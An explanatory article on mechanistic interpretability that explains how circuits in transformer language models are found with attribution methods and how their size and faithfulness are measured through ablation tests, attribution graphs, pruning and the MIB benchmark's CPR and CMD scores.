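# Size and faithfulness of circuits found by attribution methods

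## Circuits, components and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Language models have too many parts to study one by one, so many researchers use attribution methods, which score every part by its contribution to an output, and take the highest-scoring parts as the circuit. A circuit's size matters because a person can hope to follow a hundred parts but not a million. However, a small size is informative only after researchers have switched off the rest of the model and checked whether the behaviour survives.

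### The transformer as a graph

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called the logit, for how well it would continue the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and send the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately.

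Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. It adds its own output on top, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, m(i) the output of the feed-forward block, and r(0) the vector of the input token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into logits.

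A sum is easy to take apart. An attention block consists of several heads, and Elhage and colleagues show that its output is itself a sum with one term per head, so each head writes to the stream independently of its neighbours. The same holds on the reading side. A component in a late layer multiplies the whole stream by a matrix, and what it takes in therefore splits into one piece from each earlier component. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph, with a node for every component and an edge from each component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. (Layers also rescale the stream before they read it, a complication that the picture sets aside.)

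A circuit's components can be defined at different levels of detail. Attention heads are fairly coarse units. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Neurons are finer, but the term has several meanings, so two circuits of a hundred neurons each may contain rather different things. Arora and colleagues compare several kinds of neuron and get their smallest neuron circuits from the activations in the middle of a feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use "neuron" for a single coordinate of any internal vector.

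Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction v is a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero for most features. The term b is the same on every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 features for every dimension of the vector, and ε still held 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. A transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward block and predicts its output, also using a few active features, so it can stand in for the block. In both cases, a graph that accounts for the whole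 activation needs an error node for ε. Error nodes make circuit size harder to measure, because one of them can hold an entire vector of unexplained activity and still add only one to the count.

A circuit can also be defined as a set of edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Keeping a node means keeping every edge that leaves it, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, convert nodes into edges before they compare circuits. It is easy to test an edge circuit as if it were a node circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested circuits found by an edge search first with only the chosen edges intact, and then with every outgoing edge of their source components intact. Keeping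 all the outgoing edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A circuit's size as a percentage depends on what is counted. The best-known circuit in the field, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1 per cent because they count each head separately at every token position.

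### Switching a component off

The model uses those 26 heads for a task called indirect-object identification. It reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference doesn't measure how probable either name is relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and on average the right name got a probability of 49 per cent.

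Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that lacks the information of interest. GPT-2 small has three heads that Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads. At the last position of the example sentence, such a head attends mostly to "Mary" and copies the name towards the output. Researchers commonly ablate a head like this in one of three ways.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to a vector of zeros. This removes the head's information about "Mary", but also anything the head contributes on every sentence, such as a signal that some name should come next. Later layers may rely on this constant part, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

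Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set. The reference set here consists of sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Ordinary sentences from the task would make a poor reference set because each repeats a name, and the average would preserve a trace of the repetition.

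Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other sentence, so the head might now promote "Alice". Conmy and colleagues prefer it because, they argue, replacing the output with zeros or averages can put a model into states that no real input would produce. The effect depends heavily on the other sentence. If it is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the head promotes "John", and the ablation pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual inputs in a similar way.

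The same three replacements work on a single edge. Only the component at the far end of the edge then receives the new value, while all the others still receive the original. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the type of ablation partly defines the task, because a circuit has to include whatever determines that a name comes next if the replacement values are zeros, but not if they are averages.

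A second task, subject-verb agreement, recurs throughout the work on features and neurons. Given the start of a sentence, the model must predict the verb form that agrees with the subject. Marks and colleagues use four sentence structures.

| Structure | Start of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
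| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether its subject is singular or plural ("The parent" for "The parents"), and the partner serves as the other input in a comparison. Arora and colleagues measure task performance by logit difference, choose their circuits using 300 pairs per structure and test them on 40 other pairs.

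### The keep-only and knock-out tests

Ablation can test a circuit in two ways. The keep-only test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains, to test whether the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour. The knock-out test ablates only the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour is lost, to test whether the circuit is necessary.

A raw logit difference is hard to compare across tasks, so Marks and colleagues put the keep-only result on a scale, which Mueller and colleagues adopt:

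faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average logit difference, measured on the intact model for m(model), with everything outside the circuit ablated for m(circuit), and with every component ablated for m(nothing). If m(model) is 4.5, m(circuit) is 3.7 and m(nothing) is 0.5, then ablating every component lowers the logit difference by 4.0. The circuit recovers 3.2 of that, so its faithfulness is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8.

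The formula subtracts m(nothing) because an ablated model can still slightly favour the right answer for reasons unrelated to the circuit. If m(nothing) in the example rises to 2.5, faithfulness drops to 0.6, while the plain ratio of 3.7 to 4.5 stays at 0.82. Wang and colleagues used the plain ratio. Their circuit of 26 heads scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so they concluded that it achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. That figure is not quite the same quantity as a faithfulness of 0.87, because it leaves out the subtraction.

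The reported size of a circuit also depends on which parts of the model the test ablates, because it counts only components in those parts. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the feed-forward blocks on. When they did ablate every feed-forward block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Marks and colleagues start measuring at layer 2 because early components tend to handle specific words, and there is no particular reason to expect them to carry over to new sentences.

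Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push the model away from the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may do better than the whole model. Wang and colleagues found two heads that write in the opposite direction to the name they attend to, and named them Negative Name Mover Heads. If m(circuit) in the example were 5.3, faithfulness would be 4.8 divided by 4.0, or 1.2. Faithfulness is negative when a circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. If m(circuit) were 0.1, for instance, it would be −0.1.

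Whether a faithfulness of 1.2 is a good result depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for reproducing what the model does, including its faults. They split the measure into one version where higher is always better and another that takes the distance from 1, so that 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. The second is the right standard for a claim about how the model works, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

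The knock-out test uses the same scale, with the model minus the circuit in place of the circuit. If 1.3 of the logit difference remains after the knock-out, the score is 0.2, and removing the circuit has cost the model 80 per cent of the behaviour. Here the ideal is 0. (Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues publish this score under the name "completeness", a word with other meanings elsewhere in the field.)

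A circuit can pass the test of producing a behaviour on its own but fail the test of being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical routes to an answer. Either route is enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one leaves it intact. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all the Name Mover Heads together reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying.

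### Important parts and sufficient sets

An attribution method ranks a model's components. At best, the ranking is correct about each component individually, with the rest of the model in its normal state. This does not establish the stronger claim that a set of components can perform the task together when the rest of the model is ablated. Two components may each matter little individually because either can compensate for the loss of the other, and a low-ranked component may supply something that all the high-ranked ones need.

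Measuring every edge's importance directly does not guarantee a good circuit. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge alone, then built circuits from the edges with the largest effects. They scored each method by the gap between faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuits from 0.1 per cent of the edges up to all of them, so that 0 is perfect. On the indirect-object task, the exact method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a model of half a billion parameters. In Qwen-2.5, randomly ranked edges scored 0.72, and the best methods that only approximate the effects scored 0.01 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may predict joint effects badly. The second reason cannot fully explain the result, since the approximate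 methods also score edges one at a time.

The components a ranking selects can also support a convincing account while doing little on their own. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues selected 86 nodes in Pythia-70M, a small open model, few enough for people to label. The labelled graph is intelligible, with some features that detect the number of the subject, others that detect the start of the clause, and others that promote the matching verb form. It may correctly describe the influential parts, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning that about four fifths of the behaviour disappears when those parts work alone.

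Circuit research has moved from small sets found by hand to large automatic rankings. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced their 26 heads backwards from the output by hand, one intervention at a time. The next year Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input, ablating each edge in turn and deleting it if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On a task about years it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Testing each edge separately takes a lot of compute, and by the end of 2023 researchers had methods that estimate the effects of all edges together from the model's gradients. Others trained a mask over the components to find a small set that preserves the behaviour. Marks and colleagues applied the gradient scores to features in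 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoders and drew attribution graphs, each describing the computation on a particular prompt. The software package *circuit-tracer* makes such graphs by computing the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits.

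## Influence: what an attribution graph measures

Influence is the share of an output that an attribution method assigns to a component without switching anything off. It is usually an estimate, and it takes much less compute than measuring the effects of ablations.

### Scoring one component

The simplest score takes the change that an ablation would make to a component's activation and multiplies it by the gradient of the measure, which is the rate at which the measure responds to a small change in that activation:

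score = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original input, a′ is the value an ablation would replace it with, and m is the logit difference. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and the logit difference rises by 0.8 per unit of activation. Zero ablation would set the activation to 0, so the score is (0 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.6, and ablating the neuron should lower the logit difference by about 1.6. If the activation is a vector, as it is for an attention head, the score is the sum of these products over the vector's coordinates.

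Researchers call this attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and named the result edge attribution patching. They run the model once on the original input and once on an altered one to get every a and a′, then run one backward pass to get every gradient. They average the scores over many pairs of inputs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

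The score is exact only if the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′. Syed and colleagues checked this on a small model that completes docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions. They plotted each edge's score against the measured effect of ablating that edge. The correlation was weak, with a straight-line fit accounting for about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.53, so the scores tended to be about twice the true effects. For the edges with the worst overestimates, the researchers moved the activation gradually from a to a′. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the gradient at the starting point exaggerated the total change.

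Despite the poor fit, the ranking recovered circuits found by hand well. On two of three tasks, it separated the known edges from the rest better than the search by Conmy and colleagues, which actually ablates edges. A ranking can be useful even if its values are wrong, as long as the important edges mostly rank near the top. But this comparison measures agreement with earlier researchers' choices, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

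The gradient can also be zero for a component with a large effect. Suppose the logit difference depends on one activation as m = 4a − a², and a is 2 on the original input. The curve is flat there, so the score is 0, yet setting a to 0 lowers m from 4 to 0. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between a and a′. Between 2 and 0 the average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −4, the true effect. When only one component changes, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, but each point requires computing another gradient. Faster versions change many components at once, so their estimates are no longer guaranteed to approach the exact effect.

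Some measures give every component a gradient of zero. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence, which here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. It has its minimum, zero, when nothing has been ablated, so all its gradients are zero at the point where attribution patching computes them. Syed and colleagues therefore used task measures such as the logit difference.

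Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the factor (a′ − a) but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The propagation rules treat nonlinear steps as multiplications by a constant. If a nonlinear function turns an input of 2 into an output of 1.9, the rule uses the ratio 0.95 instead of the function's slope at 2. When a layer rescales its input by dividing it by a number, the rules also hold that number constant. Attribution graphs use a similar simplification.

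### From scores to a graph

An attribution graph shows how components act on one another for a single prompt, which a ranked list doesn't. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds such a graph by rewriting the model so that all direct effects between features are linear. Multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient then gives its exact direct contribution to another feature, at least within the rewritten model.

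The rewriting starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one feed-forward block, whereas each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)

where f(k) lists the strengths of the features in layer k and the matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ. A feature stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The team's largest transcoder for its 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised prediction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the corresponding figures are 30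 million, 235 and 21.7 per cent.

Cross-layer transcoders produce smaller graphs because each feature can write to many layers. A language model often strengthens the same piece of information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders represent it with a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The size of a graph therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and shortening paths this way can hide real steps. The graph from ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, a pattern missing from the cross-layer graph.

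The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of all the feed-forward outputs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent, and because small errors can build up from layer to layer.

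Half is too low for studying individual prompts, so the graph describes a local replacement model, made for a single prompt. This model adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each position reads from earlier ones) and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. It then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. The error nodes make up for whatever the features miss, so this match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that predicted nothing would also give a perfect match, with everything in the error nodes.

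With these parts frozen, the weight of an edge is the source feature's strength multiplied by a fixed connection strength. A feature's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produced them. *circuit-tracer* finds all the edges into a node with one backward pass. By default, it starts from the most likely next tokens, taking just enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

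Attribution graphs treat attention as frozen, so they don't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In simpler models, this happens because the word follows an earlier "Aunt". *Circuit Tracing* reports many prompts where this omission makes the graphs essentially useless.

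### Total influence and pruning

An edge covers only a direct effect, but a feature can also act on the output through other features. To add up all the routes, *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same target. Each entry of the resulting matrix A is the share of a target's input that comes from a given source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and total influence is the sum over all paths:

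B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers paths of one edge, A² paths of two edges, and so on. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the model.

A small invented graph shows the calculation. The prompt is "The parents", and the output is the logit of "are". The graph has one input token ("parents"), one feature that detects plural subjects, and one error node.

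| Source | Edge into the feature | Share | Edge into the logit | Share | Total influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | +3 | 0.75 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 |
| Error node | −1 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Feature | none | none | +6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The token's direct edge to the logit is weak, and most of its influence runs through the feature. The influences add up to more than 1 (1.60) because a path through the feature counts once for the feature and once for the source behind it. The error node's edge of −3 counts as much as an edge of +3 would, so influence doesn't show whether a node supports or opposes the logit. When a graph has several output logits, the calculation weights each one by its probability.

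Pruning sorts the nodes by influence, adds up their influence from the top, and keeps nodes as long as the running total stays within a chosen share of the whole, 80 per cent by default. In the example, the feature holds 37.5 per cent of the total influence, and the feature and token together hold 72 per cent. Adding the error node would bring the total to 100 per cent, so pruning drops it. A second pass scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up 98 per cent of the total score. The team chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable.

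An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Default pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The procedure computes the edges once, with every part of the model active, and then does arithmetic on the matrix A. It never runs the model on the kept nodes alone. *Circuit Tracing* describes default pruning as "only reducing the behavior explained by 20%", but that figure is a fall in the completeness score, a graph statistic, and not a measured change in the model's output. The two can differ widely because features have thresholds. A feature with an input of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.7 becomes inactive if ablation removes a fifth of its input, and everything that depends on it changes as well. The keep-only results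 in the next section come from separate experiments.

The team also chose not to test whether the simplified diagrams it draws from pruned graphs are sufficient. These diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two statistics measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than error. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from input tokens rather than error nodes. Every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other, so the two shares add up to 1. In the example, tokens account for 0.55 of the influence and error nodes for 0.45, so the replacement score is 0.55.

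The completeness score considers only the direct inputs to each node. For every node with incoming edges, it takes the share of input that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares, weighted by influence. In the example, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the token and has a weight of 0.60. The logit gets 0.70 from the token and the feature and has a weight of 1. The completeness score is (0.60 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.70) / 1.60, or 0.72. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts all of the feature's input to the logit, even though a quarter of the feature's own input is error.

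The completeness and replacement scores can differ much more in real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", *Circuit Tracing* reports a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. Ordinary transcoders give longer paths, which have more places for error to enter.

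Open-source transcoders have since reached higher values. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models differ from Anthropic's, so the gap doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better. The same transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the feed-forward outputs, so a completeness score of 0.95 is compatible with a good deal of unexplained activity. This may be partly because opposing contributions cancel within an error node before the score takes absolute values. Two features that contribute +5 and −5 to a target add 10 to the features' side of the score, whereas an error node containing the same two contributions adds nothing.

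When the scores are computed on a pruned graph, every removed node counts as error. Plotting the scores against graph size therefore shows how quickly the graph explains less as it shrinks. *Circuit Tracing* gives figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
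| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph for the same behaviour on the same prompt can have 27 or 236 nodes, depending on the chosen threshold. Neither number is the size of the smallest set of features that would produce the acronym.

### Checks against real ablations

*Circuit Tracing* tested influence by ablating features in the original model. On 20 prompts, the team ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Total influence predicted this change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's strength. The team also compared one feature's influence on another with how much the downstream feature changed when the upstream one was ablated. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

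These results are encouraging for a score that takes little compute, but the tests favoured the graph. The team kept attention patterns frozen during the ablations, so the tests could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass, because the intervention repeats nearly the same linear calculation that produced the edge. *Circuit Tracing* points this out and treats the indirect effects, through further features to the output, as the real test. In its case studies, setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the output noticeably, so the team set features to negative multiples of their normal strength and usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Such experiments support the broad claim that one group of features promotes another, but they are weaker evidence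 that the graph's exact weights are right.

A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore most reliable for short-range effects, whereas total influence multiplies shares along paths that can cross the whole model.

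*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) later found similar correlations in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image in a few steps. Its attribution graphs trace influence on one chosen feature rather than on the final image, and use the same matrix of total influence. For 30 target features, the paper compared the influence between pairs of nodes with the effects of ablation in the original model. Raising the budget from 500 to 1,500 backward passes per graph increased the Spearman correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69, but roughly doubled the size of the pruned graphs, from 317 nodes to 652.

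Mazur and colleagues also give graph sizes at each stage. For features that respond to parts of the image, the median graph began with 10,356 nodes and 1.4 million edges. Merging the copies of each node at different positions left 900 nodes, and pruning then left 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges. Error nodes, which they never prune, carried 30 per cent of the target's input in these graphs, and features carried 46 per cent. For targets that respond to the text prompt, features carried 84 per cent, so how much a graph of a few hundred nodes explains can evidently vary a lot within a single model.

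*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" between edge weights and interventions on 300 conversations. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, a fixed amount of the source feature was added throughout one turn of the conversation, and the change in the target's input was measured. The result supports the weights of the strongest direct edges, but the test didn't cover weak edges or the removal of a feature.

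A more serious problem is that standard attribution graphs include only the features that are active when researchers compute the graph, but an ablation can switch others on. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK autoencoders, which score every feature and keep only the k highest. Across five pairs of autoencoders on three small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change in feature strengths. Researchers compute a standard graph with the selection held fixed, so it gives no prediction for a feature that enters.

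Li divided the size of the prediction error by the size of the true change, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the standard graph had a median error of 0.74. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then picks the top k again. Its error was 0.12. For a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.08, because their features turn on and off gradually. The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* use neither selection rule. Their features' activations jump at a threshold, so some of the same error is likely, but Li did not measure it.

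The margin graph's better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted feature strengths into Pythia-70M and compared the change in logit difference on subject-verb agreement with the change the ablation caused. The average error was 0.29 for the margin graph and 0.15 for the standard graph, against 0.24 for predicting no change at all. When one feature replaces another in the top k, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error fixed, so the excess remained. Many of the switches that a standard graph misses may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model's computation.

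Prediction also gets harder as an intervention grows. When Li reduced a feature's strength by only a tenth, the standard graph's median error was 0.02 or less on every pair of layers. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at a position in Pythia-70M, the margin graph was no longer more accurate than the standard graph (errors of 0.67 and 0.63, respectively). Integrated gradients combined with a fresh selection of the top k had errors of at most 0.12 on the same pair, but needed five gradient calculations for each set of features. A keep-only test is a far larger intervention than any of these.

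## Sufficiency: how many attributed components reproduce a behaviour

To turn an attribution ranking into a circuit, researchers must decide how many components to keep. In most studies, they keep the k components with the highest scores, ablate the rest, measure faithfulness, and repeat with a larger k. The results form a size-faithfulness curve. The circuit's size is the smallest k at which the curve reaches the level of faithfulness the researchers require.

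### The size-faithfulness curve

The curve always starts at 0, with every component ablated, and ends at 1, where the circuit is the whole model. With a good ranking, the curve rises steeply and then levels off near 1, while with a poor one it stays near 0 until the circuit includes most of the model.

Faithfulness doesn't have to rise with every component added. Ranking by signed score leaves the components that work against the right answer until last, so faithfulness can climb well above 1 and then fall as they are added. Ranking by absolute score mixes them with the helpful components, so faithfulness may drop whenever a strong harmful one is added.

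One set of scores is enough for the whole curve, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. After scoring, each size needs only a keep-only test. Methods that train a mask usually need a new training run for each size.

Mueller and colleagues reduce the curve to two summary numbers, so that they can compare methods without picking a size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, then

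CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and a higher value is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and the ideal is 0. Since k runs from 0 to 1, CPR is simply the average faithfulness over all sizes, and CMD the average distance from 1. In practice the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines.

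On this axis, a node counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as the same fraction of those edges. For example, if a block has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing edges, including 192 of its neurons adds 25 edges to the circuit's size.

### What the MIB benchmark found

The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and four kinds of task. The tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit sums, multiple-choice questions about an object whose colour the prompt gives, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Every test replaces the activations outside the circuit with their values on a counterfactual input. These are the CMD scores for Llama 3.1, the only model with results on all the tasks.

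| Ranking | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Edges, with integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

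Attribution finds edges that matter. On the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks, the curves for edge rankings are close to 1 at nearly every circuit size that carries weight in the average. All four attribution rankings do worse on the multiple-choice and science questions. Node rankings do badly on every task, and on the science questions they barely beat random edges. Mueller and colleagues put this down largely to the number of edges each node adds.

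The replacement values used for scoring also matter. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the scores used counterfactual values and 0.28 when they used averages. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that scores computed with counterfactual values have an advantage, because the benchmark tests all circuits with those values.

For one part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then checked how often a ranking placed an edge of that circuit above an edge outside it. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing should give about 0.5 (random scores came out at 0.44). Attribution patching with integrated gradients reached 0.71 or 0.81, depending on the version. Ranking edges by the exact effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.28, so edges of the true circuit tended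 to rank below the others. The exact method also did badly on Qwen-2.5. In both cases, accurately measuring each edge by itself was a poor guide to which edges belong together.

A CMD near zero does not imply a small circuit. A ranking whose circuits recover nothing at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of the edges and everything from 1 per cent upwards would have a CMD of 0.0065, shown in the table as 0.01. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,000 edges, this ranking would fail completely with 160 edges and work with 320, yet its CMD would be almost the same as that of a ranking that needs only 32.

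### Objections to CPR

The same weighting affects CPR. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with the neuron study, objects that the benchmark measures circuits on a roughly logarithmic grid of sizes but averages the results on a linear scale. Half the score comes from circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the edges, and another 30 per cent from circuits with 20 to 50 per cent. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges, the only ones that anyone could hope to read, together contribute under 1 per cent of the score.

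This is also why a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the edges are included, then must reach 1 when all of them are. The area under the straight line between the last two points is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The random CMD scores in the table are about 0.75 because CMD measures the remaining area, 1 − 0.25.

The more serious objection is that faithfulness can exceed 1, because the logit difference has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at some sizes can hide a failure at others. Suppose a ranking gives a faithfulness of 0 up to 10 per cent of the edges, 2 at both 20 and 50 per cent, and 1 for the whole model. Its CPR is 1.45, which is higher than the 1 that a ranking would get if it matched the model exactly at every size.

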